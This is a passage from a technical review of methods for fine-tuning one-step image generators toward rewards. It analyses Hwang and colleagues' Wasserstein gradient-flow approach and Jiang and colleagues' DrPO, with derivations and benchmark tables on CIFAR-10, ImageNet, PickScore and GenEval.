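For the reward that asks for dogs, Hwang and colleagues used another form of SFT. It takes the k best pictures, forms their reward-weighted blend, and penalises the distance between this blend and the mean of the k outputs:

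L = ‖(1/k) Σ G_θ(zᵢ) − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖².

The derivative with respect to each output is the same vector, so the loss pushes all k pictures in the same direction. The loss is zero for any k pictures with the right average, even if each of them looks bad.

The CIFAR-10 results show clear signs of averaging. The untuned generator's images had a mean JPEG size of 1.30 KB. SFT reduced this to 0.96 KB when the reward favoured large files and 0.89 KB when it favoured small ones. RWR reduced it to 0.92 KB and 0.86 KB, respectively. Files shrank by about the same amount whichever size the reward favoured. Blurring would explain this, because blurred images compress well and each round of training starts from the previous round's images.

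Blending does less harm when it involves only pictures that are close together. Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *JKO-GRPO*, build this into a regression method for robot control. For each sampled action xᵢ they compute a target yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with

wᵢⱼ ∝ exp[(Aⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2τ))/κ],

where Aⱼ is the score of action j relative to its group, τ is now a step size, and κ controls the softness of the choice. As κ goes to zero, each action moves to whichever sampled action has the best score after subtracting the cost of travel. With τ = 1, an action whose score is 2 higher attracts a neighbour at distance 1, where travel costs 0.5, but not one at distance 3, where it costs 4.5. This might work less well for images, since pictures in a small batch are usually far apart and few would have a near neighbour to move to.

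### The JKO step

Hwang and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, also charges for travel, but it can move a picture to places where the batch contains no sample. Its measure of distance between two distributions ρ and σ is the squared Wasserstein distance,

W₂²(ρ, σ) = min E‖x − y‖²,

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing samples x from ρ with samples y from σ. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape it should take, this is the lowest cost of moving the sand when cost grows with the square of the distance.

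The method divides fine-tuning into steps. From the current distribution ρₖ, each step moves to the distribution that solves

ρₖ₊₁ = argmin over ρ of [W₂²(ρₖ, ρ)/(2h) + D(ρ‖q∗)].

Minimizing the divergence D, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, moves ρ toward the tilted target q∗, while the transport cost keeps it near ρₖ. A larger h gives the transport cost less weight and so allows a longer step. This is the JKO scheme, named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, who proposed it in 1998. As h shrinks, the steps approach the Wasserstein gradient flow, a continuous path along which D decreases as fast as possible per unit of distance.

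In one dimension the step has an exact solution. Let the reference be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let r(x) = x, and let β = 1. Tilting shifts the mean to 1 and leaves the variance alone. If the current distribution has mean m and variance 1, the new mean m′ minimises (m′ − m)²/(2h) + (m′ − 1)²/2, so

m′ = (m + h)/(1 + h).

With h = 1, each step covers half the remaining distance, so the means are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. With h = 0.1, each step covers about 9% of it. The sequence converges to 1 for every positive h, so the transport cost affects only the speed of convergence.

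Hwang and colleagues describe their method as the first framework based on Wasserstein gradient flow and optimal transport for reward-guided fine-tuning of one-step generators. The claim is limited to that approach, since two earlier methods that they cite, RLCM and Jia and colleagues' surrogate method, had already tuned few-step generators toward rewards. Kwon and colleagues describe Hwang and colleagues' work as concurrent with their own.

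### From densities to two networks

The divergence D(ρ‖q∗) compares two densities that nobody can compute for images. An identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces them with a search over functions φ:

KL(ρ‖q∗) = max over φ of { −E_ρ[φ(x)] + E_q∗[1 − exp(−φ(y))] }.

The right-hand side needs only samples from the two distributions, and the maximum lies at φ = log(q∗/ρ). Inserting this into the JKO step gives the semi-dual form, in which a single function φ, the potential, stands in for the density comparison. For a fixed φ, every old picture x moves to the place y with the smallest value of

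‖x − y‖²/(2h) − φ(y).

One network represents the potential, and another learns where to move each image. Training alternates between the two, much as it does between the discriminator and generator in adversarial training. *Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) introduced this setup for training generators from data.

Earlier JKO models trained a separate network for each step. A sample at step k had to pass through all the networks before it, so training time grew with the square of the number of steps. In *Scalable Wasserstein Gradient Flow for Generative Modeling through Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Choi, Choi and Kang (2024) instead train one network to map noise directly to the latest distribution. A frozen copy from the previous step, G_old, generates the old pictures. Training time then grows in proportion to the number of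 steps, and the finished generator needs only one call per picture. Hwang and colleagues use this design and start from a pretrained one-step generator.

It remains to sample from q∗, which is the distribution the method is trying to learn. Importance sampling avoids the need. Because q∗ equals exp(βr)/M times the reference density, where M is the normaliser earlier written Z, any average over q∗ is a weighted average over the reference:

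E_q∗[g(y)] = E_ref[g(y) exp(βr(y))/M].

Training then repeats the following loop:

1. Draw noise vectors z, compute the old pictures y = G_old(z) and score them. Update M as a running average of exp(βr(y)).
2. Compute the new pictures x = G_θ(z). Update the potential to lower φ(x) + exp(−φ(y)) · exp(βr(y))/M. This reduces φ on the generator's current output and raises it on old pictures, most of all on those with a high reward.
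3. Draw new noise and update the generator to lower ‖G_θ(z) − G_old(z)‖²/(2h) − φ(G_θ(z)).
4. After a set number of rounds, copy G_θ into G_old and begin the next JKO step.

The reward appears only in step 1, as a number attached to a picture from a frozen generator. Training never differentiates it, and a JPEG encoder will do as well as a neural network. The generator does follow a gradient, but it is that of φ. At the exact solution of a JKO step toward the tilted target, each picture's displacement satisfies

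(x_new − x_old)/h = ∇φ(x_new) = β∇r + ∇log p_ref − ∇log ρ_new,

with every term evaluated at x_new. The potential therefore has to recover the slope of the reward from weighted examples, along with the slopes of the two log-densities. How well it can do this depends on how many examples carry weight.

### How many pictures in a batch count

When weights are unequal, a batch of N pictures carries less information than N equally weighted ones. A standard heuristic is the effective sample size, which *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) gives as

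ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals N for equal weights and 1 when a single picture has all the weight.

On ImageNet, Hwang and colleagues standardise the rewards, subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, before they compute w = exp(βr). If the standardised rewards follow a normal distribution, the average of w is exp(β²/2) and the average of w² is exp(2β²). For a large sample the effective fraction is therefore

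ESS/N = [exp(β²/2)]² / exp(2β²) = exp(−β²).

Their batch contained 32 pictures. With β = 1, the setting for the two JPEG rewards, the large-sample formula gives an effective fraction of 0.37, or about 12 pictures. With β = 3, the setting for the two colour rewards, it gives 0.00012, or 0.004 of a picture, which is impossible because the effective size can't be below one. The formula fails at β = 3 because half of the tilted distribution lies more than three standard deviations above the reference mean, where only one reference picture in 740 falls. About 96% of batches contain no such picture. If the 32 scores are spread like a typical normal sample, the best picture carries about 60% of the weight at β = 3, and the effective size is about 2.5. At β = 1, the effective size is about 15.

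At β = 3, each update of the potential thus depends mainly on one picture. Later batches average out some of the noise, since M is a running average and the potential keeps learning, but they can't supply the samples missing from the top of the distribution. In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to many-step methods that estimate averages of exponentiated rewards, because a few high-scoring samples can dominate the estimate.

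The CIFAR-10 experiments used β = 20, apparently on unstandardised rewards. If so, a picture whose file is 0.1 KB larger gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight, which may be mild or severe depending on how much file sizes vary.

### Results on toy data and CIFAR-10

In the toy test, the generator starts with a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, and the reward has eight peaks, so the target is eight separate clusters in a ring. After 25,000 iterations, the transport method had split the cloud into all eight clusters. After 20,000 iterations, the SFT, RWR and DPO baselines had either produced a continuous ring through the targets or missed the separate clusters. Mode averaging would produce such a ring, because it places points between neighbouring clusters. The evidence is limited to scatter plots from one task, with no count of stray points or of the share of points in each cluster.

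Choi and colleagues offer better support for taking several steps. On two toy datasets, a version with one transport step covered only the clusters near the starting point, while a version with twenty steps covered all of them. On CIFAR-10, using several steps instead of one lowered FID from 7.53 to 2.62. However, their target was a fixed set of real images.

On CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a MeanFlow generator for 5,000 iterations toward large JPEG files, small JPEG files, or dogs. The dog reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the class "dog".

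| Task and measure | Untuned | SFT | RWR | DPO | Transport steps, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large files: reward | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Large files: FID | 2.90 | 109.8 | 162.1 | 17.5 | 55.9 |
| Small files: reward | −1.30 | −0.89 | −0.86 | −1.28 | −0.95 |
| Small files: FID | 2.90 | 163.4 | 175.1 | 60.3 | 161.9 |
| Dogs: reward | −7.71 | −3.82 | −5.56 | −8.18 | −0.87 |
| Dogs: FID | 2.90 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 2.90 | 67.7 |

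The dog task shows the largest gain. Its mean log-probability of −0.87 corresponds to a typical probability of 42%, up from 0.04% before fine-tuning. The FID of 67.7 compares the output with images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so even a perfect generator of dogs would score badly. An FID against real dogs alone would show how much of the increase comes from damage to the generator rather than from producing only dogs. DPO has the same FID as the untuned generator and a slightly worse reward, so it seems to have barely changed the generator.

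For small files, SFT and RWR both reached a better reward than the transport method. All three have FIDs above 160, which suggests badly damaged pictures whichever method produced them. For large files the transport method did clearly better than the baselines, and the strongest evidence for it comes from a sweep over β:

| β | Reward (KB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.29 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 5.43 |
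| 3 | 1.42 | 9.32 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 24.99 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 56.96 |

These FIDs use 20,000 generated images instead of 50,000, which explains the small differences from the previous table. At β = 3 the method had a higher reward than DPO (1.42 against 1.36) and a lower FID (9.32 against 17.5). This comparison is more informative than the one at β = 20, where both the reward and the FID are higher.

Hwang and colleagues also compare the sweep with published results for a diffusion model that took 20 sampling steps. At a reward of 1.40, two fine-tuning methods for that model, q-Learning and DPOK, had FIDs of 89.79 and 138.89, against 9.32 for the one-step generator at 1.42. Much of the gap to q-Learning comes from the starting generators. The diffusion model started with a reward of 1.10 and an FID of 29.90, so its pictures were already worse and its reward had further to rise. Measured from the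 starting points, similar gains in reward raised FID by similar amounts. With q-Learning, a gain of 0.20 KB raised the diffusion model's FID by 20.7, while a gain of 0.24 KB raised the one-step generator's by 21.1.

### Results on ImageNet

At 256×256 pixels, Hwang and colleagues compared the transport method only with DPO, because no other baseline had improved the large-file reward on CIFAR-10. They trained both methods for 16,000 iterations, with batches of 32 for the transport method and groups of 8 for DPO. Two of the four rewards were again JPEG file sizes, the third measured how close an image was to its black-and-white version, and the fourth was the CLIP similarity between the image and the word "red". They used the LAION aesthetic score as a held-out score.

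| Task | Method | Reward | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large files | Untuned | 30.98 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| | DPO | 37.87 | 4.25 | 32.89 |
| | Transport steps | 46.68 | 4.92 | 27.57 |
| Small files | Untuned | −30.98 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| | DPO | −18.01 | 4.32 | 45.18 |
| | Transport steps | −19.20 | 4.55 | 38.92 |
| Black and white | Untuned | −6.16 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| | DPO | −8.78 | 4.54 | 35.36 |
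| | Transport steps | −4.80 | 4.64 | 58.61 |
| Red | Untuned | 12.83 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| | DPO | 16.01 | 4.34 | 30.51 |
| | Transport steps | 18.02 | 4.61 | 59.68 |

The transport method reached a higher reward than DPO on three of the four tasks and a better aesthetic score on all four. Its aesthetic score rose by 0.25 points on the large-file task and fell by at most 0.12 on any other, while DPO's fell by 0.13 to 0.42. This suggests that the transport method is less prone to reward hacking, to the extent that the aesthetic score captures quality. On the black-and-white task, DPO peaked at 4,000 iterations and finished below the untuned generator, so stopping early would have made it a stronger baseline.

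On the two colour tasks, the transport method has a much worse FID than DPO. Hwang and colleagues argue that the tilted target lies far from the original data, so any method that approaches it must raise the FID, and that their method raised it more because it maximised the reward better.

A distant target raises FID, but that does not explain all the results. On the large-file task, the transport method had both the higher reward and the lower FID, so FID doesn't simply follow reward. On the black-and-white task, where a perfect score is 0, the reward rose from −6.16 to −4.80. The pictures lost only about 22% of their average colourfulness, but their FID rose from 3.41 to 58.61. Removing 22% of the colour from the untuned generator's pictures and computing their FID would show how much of this increase comes from the missing colour. If that FID were far below 58, most of the increase would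 be due to something else.

On ImageNet, DPO, unlike the transport method, had an extra penalty on the distance from the fixed pretrained model. This penalty probably kept DPO's FID down.

### A target that moves with the generator

Hwang and colleagues argue that the transport cost keeps changes to the pretrained distribution small, which mitigates both reward hacking and mode collapse. Their final algorithm weakens this argument because it changes where the weighted images come from. The first version of their objective uses images from the pretrained generator, but the version they use takes them from G_old, which they replace with the current generator after every step. Each new tilted target is therefore based on the latest generator instead of the pretrained one.

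The consequence follows from the printed objective, though the derivation here is not theirs. Suppose that each step were solved exactly and travel cost nothing. The first step would produce p_ref exp(βr)/Z. The second would multiply this by exp(βr) again, and after k steps the distribution would be

ρₖ(x) = p_ref(x) exp(kβr(x)) / Zₖ.

Over the 20 steps of the ImageNet runs, β = 1 would act like β = 20 and β = 3 like β = 60. In the earlier example with photographs, drawings and oil paintings, one step at β = 1 should leave 74% photographs. Three steps would leave 13%, and ten would leave almost none. Standardising the rewards could speed up this decline, because dividing by a shrinking spread enlarges the remaining differences.

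Fan and colleagues prove the same result for flow-matching models that repeatedly train on their own reward-weighted samples. They also show that, when a single picture has the highest reward, the model converges to generating only that picture. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with a CLIP reward and no penalty, the model produced nearly identical images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) similarly concludes that when models are retrained on their own selected output, the expected reward rises and its variance goes to zero.

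The transport penalty slows this process but does not stop it. In the one-dimensional example, a fixed target has mean 1 and the generator settles there. With a moving target, the target mean is always m + 1, so each step adds h/(1 + h) to the generator's mean. With h = 1, the generator reaches a mean of 10 after 20 steps and keeps going. The penalty depends only on the distance from the previous step, so dividing a long move into short ones reduces the total penalty. Twenty steps of length s add up to 20s²/(2h), while a single move of length 20s gives 400s²/(2h). Fan and colleagues and Mammadov and colleagues instead define their transport penalties relative to the fixed pretrained model.

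Very small steps don't restore the original reference either. The previous generator's density now replaces p_ref in the formula for a picture's displacement. As h goes to zero, ρ_new approaches that density, so the two density terms cancel and only β∇r remains. Each picture then moves in the direction that increases its reward fastest, which is the motion Kwon and colleagues derive for a gradient flow whose only objective is the expected reward. Pictures would stay near their own reward peaks instead of all moving to the highest one, but variety around each peak would shrink, and nothing would keep the pictures realistic. The convergence theorem that Hwang and colleagues cite does not apply here, since it concerns a fixed target with a single peak.

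The size and number of the steps therefore restrain the method, as does stopping each step after 800 iterations, before it is fully solved. The ImageNet runs used h = 15, and the paper doesn't test other values or the method without the transport term. Even the strength of the penalty at h = 15 is unclear. The generator works on latents of 4,096 numbers. Under the printed formula, moving each number by 0.1 adds a penalty of 4,096 × 0.01/30 ≈ 1.4, which is substantial compared with a potential that represents a log-ratio of densities. Choi and colleagues, whose algorithm this one follows, divide the penalty by the number of dimensions in their image experiments. With that convention, the same move would add only 0.0003, and the transport term would be almost absent. Step size can matter a good deal. In Choi and colleagues' tests, doubling h from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the FID of the Kullback–Leibler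 version from 2.62 to 6.11.

In one experiment, on the CIFAR-10 dog task, Hwang and colleagues found that the moving reference worked better than the fixed one. With the moving reference, the reward rose steadily and the FID grew gradually. With the fixed reference, the reward improved far more slowly, and the FID jumped at about iteration 3,000 before recovering. After 5,000 iterations, the moving version produced clear dogs, while the fixed version produced washed-out ones. The moving version also had the lower FID at any given reward.

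This result is compatible with the derivation. A fixed target may be less sharp but harder to learn, since the generator's pictures soon differ from the weighted examples and the potential can then separate the two groups too easily to give useful directions. Updating the reference keeps the two groups close, which makes each step easier to learn even though the final target becomes sharper. The dog task is also a weak test for collapse. At β = 20 the first tilt removes nearly everything that isn't a dog, and later tilts favour the dogs that the classifier recognises most confidently. A shrinking range of poses or breeds would hardly affect the reward, and FID against all ten classes can't isolate it.

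The paper reports no direct measure of diversity, such as the average feature distance between images, for any of its image tasks. All training runs used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. One could test the effect of the moving target directly by training with β = 1 for three times as many steps and comparing the result with β = 3. If the two matched in reward and diversity, β would mainly control the speed of training, and the stopping time would determine how far the generator departs from its reference.

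Hwang and colleagues name the lack of text-to-image experiments as a limitation. Extending the method to prompts would require changing the weights, because the algorithm keeps one running average M but the tilted target has a separate normaliser for each prompt. With a shared M, prompts that naturally score high would receive most of the weight, so the potential would partly learn to favour those prompts rather than better images.

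## Ranking samples and pushing the generator toward the better ones

When β is high, one or two pictures can dominate a batch weighted by exp(βr), and the right β depends on the scale of the reward. Drifting Preference Optimization (DrPO), which Jiang and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids both problems by using only the order of the scores. It compares pictures that the generator has just made for the same prompt, and moves them toward the better ones and away from the worse ones. To do this, it uses a drift field, which Deng and colleagues introduced for training one-step generators on real images.

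### One update

For a single prompt c, the procedure is as follows.

1. The generator makes 24 candidates, xᵢ = G_θ(zᵢ, c). The frozen reference generator makes 24 pictures from the same noise vectors.
2. The reward function scores the candidates. The method draws 12 random pairs and labels the higher-scoring picture in each pair the winner and the other the loser. A picture can appear in several pairs.
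3. A frozen encoder φ converts each picture into features, fᵢ = φ(xᵢ). The default encoder is a masked autoencoder with 340 million parameters, which learned by filling in hidden parts of image latents.
4. The winners and losers define a preference field V_pref, which attracts features toward winners and repels them from losers.
5. The reference pictures define a second field, the reference drift V_ref, which pulls the candidates back toward what the reference generator produces.
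6. The generator learns to move each candidate's features along the combined field V = V_pref + λV_ref.

With K = 24 candidates and a step size η, the loss for the last step is

L = (1/2K) Σ ‖fᵢ − sg(fᵢ + ηV(fᵢ))‖².

Since the stop-gradient sg makes the shifted features a constant, the derivative of the loss is simply

∇_θ L = −(η/K) Σ (∂fᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ V(fᵢ).

The field thus replaces the reward gradient in the chain rule. Backpropagation runs through the encoder and the generator, but not through the reward function or the field.

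Each update uses 768 candidates from 32 prompts. Jiang and colleagues train only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen network. The finished generator runs without the encoder or the reference, so it still makes a picture in one call.

### The dipole reward

Jiang and colleagues derive the preference field from an artificial reward in feature space. With aⱼ⁺ for the features of the winner in pair j, aⱼ⁻ for those of the loser, and a kernel k that is large for similar features, it is

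R_dipole(f) = exp(E(f)), with E(f) = γ Σⱼ [k(f, aⱼ⁺) − k(f, aⱼ⁻)].

E is high near winners and low near losers, and γ sets its strength. The name refers to a pair of opposite electric charges. For a Gaussian kernel of unit width, k(f, a) = exp(−‖f − a‖²/2), the derivative of k with respect to f is k(f, a)(a − f), so

∇ log R_dipole(f) = γ Σⱼ [k(f, aⱼ⁺)(aⱼ⁺ − f) − k(f, aⱼ⁻)(aⱼ⁻ − f)].

This is V_pref, the analytic derivative of the kernel formula. The target reward affects it only through the labels "winner" and "loser". An object counter or a remote scoring service can supply those labels as well as a neural network can.

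In a one-dimensional example, one winner is at 1 and one loser is at −1. A sample at 0 is at distance 1 from both, where the kernel is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607. Attraction to the winner and repulsion from the loser both push it to the right, for a total of about 1.21γ. A sample at 1 gets no pull from the winner, but the loser still pushes it to the right by 0.27γ. The forces balance at about 1.20, slightly beyond the winner. At 5, the net pull back toward the winner is a negligible 0.0013γ.

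Jiang and colleagues consider this locality important because a sample far from all the scored pictures should not move based on evidence from elsewhere. Their one-step DPO baseline lacks this property because it pushes every picture for a prompt in the same direction.

### The reference drift

The second field approximates the gradient of the usual penalty for leaving the reference. In feature space, the gradient of −λ KL(p_θ‖p_ref) along a sample's path is

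λ [∇ log p_ref(f) − ∇ log p_θ(f)].

Neither density has a usable formula, but samples give an estimate. Placing a Gaussian kernel of unit width on every sample produces a smooth density, and the slope of its logarithm at f is m(f) − f, where m(f) is the kernel-weighted mean of the samples near f. Subtracting the estimate for the current generator from that for the reference cancels f:

V_ref(f) = m_ref(f) − m_θ(f).

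This is the drift of the original drifting model, with reference pictures in place of real ones. It compares neighbourhoods and doesn't tie each picture to the reference picture generated from the same noise, so a candidate can change a lot if it stays in a region the reference also covers.

### What normalisation does to locality

In the training code, Jiang and colleagues compute both fields with a more elaborate estimator, adapted from drifting models, instead of the unmodified dipole formula. This estimator changes how the push depends on distance.

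The estimator first divides all distances by the average distance in the batch. It then computes kernel values between each candidate and each winner or loser, and normalises them twice with a softmax, which rescales a set of positive values so that they add up to one. One softmax runs over the winners and losers for each candidate, the other over the candidates for each winner or loser, and the geometric mean of the two results gives the weights. Let A⁺ be a candidate's total weight on winners, A⁻ its total weight on losers, and m⁺ and m⁻ the weighted means of the winners and of the losers. The printed formula for the field then simplifies to

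V(f) = A⁺A⁻ (m⁺ − m⁻).

Finally, the estimator divides the field by its root-mean-square (RMS) size over all candidates and feature coordinates. It repeats the calculation for several kernel widths and adds up the results.

With the winner at 1 and the loser at −1, m⁺ − m⁻ is always 2, so every sample moves right. If the batch contains only one sample and the estimator uses one kernel width, dividing by the RMS size makes the push exactly 1, whether the sample is at 0 or 5. A sample at 5 therefore moves away from the winner, whereas the dipole formula would pull it slightly toward the winner.

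The push becomes partly local again when the batch contains several samples, because the RMS step rescales every sample's push by the same factor. With samples at 0 and 5 and a kernel width equal to the average distance, the far sample gets about a fifth of the near sample's push. Under the dipole formula, it gets about a thousandth. With a kernel width of 0.2 times the average distance, the far sample gets almost no push. But the estimator gives every width the same overall strength, so narrow kernels can't cancel the effect of wide ones on distant samples.

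Locality is therefore only relative. If the kernel is narrow, pictures near the evidence move more than distant ones in the same batch, but the batch as a whole always gets a full-size push, even when the 24 candidates are almost equally good and their order is mostly noise. Only averaging over prompts and updates removes that noise.

In online training, the winners and losers come from the same 24 candidates that the field moves, so each winner's nearest winner is itself. With a narrow kernel, m⁺ is then close to the winner's own position, and the field mainly pushes it away from losers. For the same reason, a loser is drawn mainly toward winners. In the manuscript on the project page, which describes an earlier version of the estimator, Jiang and colleagues mention masking these self-matches only for the reference drift.

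How exactly the kernel falls off with distance seems to matter little in practice. Four kernel shapes gave PickScores between 23.50 and 23.63 on SD-Turbo, whose untuned score is 21.88. Changing η tenfold also had almost no effect, with scores from 23.46 to 23.53. The η result is less informative than it seems, because η multiplies the whole gradient of the loss and the optimiser, AdamW, divides gradients by their typical size. A constant factor therefore largely cancels, and the learning rate controls the step size.

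### What ranking keeps and discards

DrPO's labels depend only on the order of the scores, so candidates scoring 21.0, 21.1 and 24.0 get the same labels as candidates scoring 21.0, 22.5 and 24.0. DrPO therefore treats a large improvement the same as a difference within the reward model's error. But a single extreme score can't dominate training, and multiplying all scores by ten or taking their exponential doesn't change the labels, so developers don't have to match β to the reward's scale.

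A short calculation, which Jiang and colleagues do not give, shows what the ranks retain. Let s(f) be the average share of the generator's pictures for the prompt that score below a picture with features f. In a random pair, such a picture wins with probability s and loses with probability 1 − s. With many samples and a narrow kernel, A⁺ and A⁻ approach multiples of s and 1 − s, and m⁺ − m⁻ approaches a multiple of the slope of log[s/(1 − s)]. Before the RMS step, the preference field is therefore proportional to

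s(1 − s) ∇ log[s/(1 − s)] = ∇s.

The field pushes pictures toward higher percentile ranks. If the features determine the reward, ∇s points in the same direction as the reward's own slope, and ranking changes only the size of the slope, by a factor that depends on how many pictures have similar scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a picture two standard deviations above average gets about one seventh of the push of an average picture, for the same slope in the reward. A batch of 24 in a space with hundreds of dimensions is far from the limit where this calculation holds, so it describes the field's tendency but not its accuracy.

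It also identifies the distribution that the two fields would target without RMS normalisation, which is p_ref exp(s/λ), up to a constant in the exponent. This is the reward-tilted distribution with percentile rank s in place of reward. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the tilt favours the best picture over the worst by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). But s compares a picture with the current generator's output, so the same picture ranks lower as the generator improves, and one picture in a random pair always ranks above the other, however good both are.

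DrPO could take reward gaps into account without differentiating the reward. *ReAlign* (2026), a method for reordering lists of recommendations, ranks candidates with a loss whose strength depends on the standardised gaps between their rewards. It needs the generator's log-likelihoods, which a one-step image generator lacks, but the same idea would fit DrPO's estimator, which already has a weight for every winner and loser. Jiang and colleagues set all these weights to one. Weighting by standardised gaps instead would reduce the influence of winners and losers with similar rewards, and the estimator would still not depend on the reward's scale.

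### Results with PickScore

The main experiments use PickScore as the target reward and training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of prompts and human choices between images. The tests use 424 held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts and 1,632 prompts from Parti-Prompts. The table gives PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uses reward gradient | SDXL-Turbo, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL-Turbo, Parti | SD-Turbo, Pick-a-Pic | SD-Turbo, Parti |
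|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 22.45 | 22.77 | 21.88 | 22.29 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 24.45 | 24.34 | 24.69 | 23.07 |
| VGG-Flow | Yes | 24.27 | 23.98 | 23.73 | 22.99 |
| DPO | No | 22.77 | 22.85 | 22.02 | 22.39 |
| PSO | No | 22.56 | 22.87 | 21.88 | 22.29 |
| GRPO | No | 22.50 | 22.80 | 21.98 | 22.35 |
| DrPO | No | 23.66 | 23.71 | 23.49 | 22.99 |

On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DrPO achieves about 60% of DRaFT's gain without using the reward gradient. On Parti-Prompts, the share is again 60% for SDXL-Turbo but 90% for SD-Turbo. No other gradient-free method gains more than 0.32 points in any column. Among the gradient-free methods, DrPO also has the highest aesthetic score and ImageReward in all four settings.

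The tables have no error bars, but they include several results for what appears to be the same DrPO configuration on SD-Turbo, with PickScores from 23.40 to 23.55. The gains over the untuned generator are ten times this spread, so they are unlikely to be noise.

The size of DrPO's advantage over other gradient-free methods is harder to judge, because Jiang and colleagues adapted DPO and GRPO to one-step generators themselves, and both versions have design weaknesses. Their GRPO tries only one fixed perturbation per noise vector. Their DPO, according to its printed algorithm, learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while DrPO ranks new images from the current generator at every update. The comparison with DPO therefore changes both the data and the update rule.

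One-step DPO can also train on images the generator produces during training. Hwang and colleagues' version contrasts high- and low-scoring candidates, and on CIFAR-10 it raised a reward that favors large image files. Their task is too different to compare the two baselines directly, so it is unclear how much of DPO's weak result in the table comes from DPO itself and how much from the fixed pairs. Running DPO on DrPO's 24 ranked candidates, with the same encoder, would show how much the drift field itself contributes.

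Using more candidates raised the PickScore moderately, from 23.24 with 16 candidates to 23.53 with 24 and 23.57 with 32. The gain from 24 to 32 is smaller than the spread between repeated results, so the benefit seems to level off at about 24.

### Large rewards and rewards without a gradient

Avoiding the reward gradient saves the most time when the scorer is large. With HPSv3 as the target, an update of 192 images took 21.62 seconds with DRaFT and 6.17 seconds with DrPO, making DrPO 3.51 times as fast. The backward pass fell from 9.99 to 0.34 seconds, which accounts for 9.65 of the 15.45 seconds saved. Part of the rest may come from the much smaller batches that DRaFT needed to fit into memory.

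The speed-up is per update, and an update that follows the exact reward gradient may raise the score more than one that follows an estimate from 16 ranked pictures. The methods should therefore be compared by their scores after equal training time. Jiang and colleagues plot HPSv3 scores against hours of training on their project page and report faster progress with DrPO. They acknowledge that the advantage would shrink with a scorer that needs little compute, because DrPO still has to generate, score and encode its candidates.

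GenEval's reward has no useful gradient. Jiang and colleagues trained SD-Turbo separately for each of the benchmark's six tasks, using new prompts built from the same templates and removing any that also appeared in the test.

| GenEval task | SD-Turbo (%) | With DrPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Two objects | 46.5 | 55.6 |
| Counting | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| Colours | 83.8 | 87.2 |
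| Position | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Colours assigned to two objects | 9.0 | 13.0 |

Every task improved, although the generator still places objects correctly in only 13% of cases. The test has 553 prompts, or about 92 per task, so with one picture per prompt a gain of five points would be about five more correct pictures. For the position task alone, that could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain gains on all six tasks, because if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise only about once in 64 tries. The scores come from six specialised generators, and training a single generator on all six tasks might give smaller gains.

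Ranking also has difficulty when the checker returns only right or wrong, because most pairs on a hard task are then ties. At a success rate of 8%, only about 15% of random pairs, or fewer than two of the twelve, contain one correct and one incorrect picture. DrPO's definition of a pair allows ties, so the labels on the other pairs would be arbitrary. If all 24 candidates for a prompt failed, the push would still be full size after RMS normalisation, but its direction would carry no information about the task. Skipping tied pairs would be a simple fix.

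### Dependence on the encoder

The choice of features matters far more than the kernel or the step size. These are the results on SD-Turbo with PickScore as the target:

| Features | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 21.88 | 6.054 |
| Masked autoencoder, default layers | 23.55 | 6.513 |
| Masked autoencoder, last layer only | 23.48 | 6.506 |
| DINOv2 on decoded pictures | 22.28 | 6.252 |
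| Raw latents | 20.52 | 4.543 |

With raw latents, DrPO left the generator clearly worse than it was before training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the drift needs a space where neighbouring points are pictures with similar content. In raw latents, two pictures of the same dog in different positions can be far apart. Averaging several winners also gives a blend, and without the encoder the generator can move directly toward it. Squared error produces the same mode averaging in regression. With encoder features, the generator has to produce a picture whose features have moved in the right direction, and a blend of pictures usually won't have those features.

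RMS normalisation probably makes the damage worse. If the features contain little information about the reward, s(f) is nearly flat and the true preference field is close to zero, but the estimator still scales the remaining noise up to a full step.

DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, achieved only about a quarter of the default encoder's gain, so a strong encoder is not necessarily a suitable one. Because the default encoder can't process SDXL-Turbo's latents, Jiang and colleagues replaced it for that model with a masked autoencoder that works on decoded images. This produced a gain of 1.21 points, which shows that DrPO does not depend on one particular encoder.

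The claim that DrPO can use any black-box reward also depends on having suitable features. The software accepts any score, but the DrPO paper warns that the drift may be only weakly related to the target if the features do not represent counts, layout, lettering or fine details of identity. The counting result suggests that the default encoder represents number to some extent. The paper reports no test with lettering.

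### The effect of the reference drift

Including the reference drift changed the scores only slightly. It lowered PickScore from 23.55 to 23.49 and the aesthetic score from 6.603 to 6.485, but raised CLIP similarity from 25.88 to 26.22 and HPSv2, another preference score, from 34.85 to 35.07. The untuned generator's CLIP similarity is 26.47, so the drift recovered more than half of the CLIP similarity lost in fine-tuning without it. The gain in HPSv2 is less certain, because two runs of what appears to be the full method differ by 0.17.

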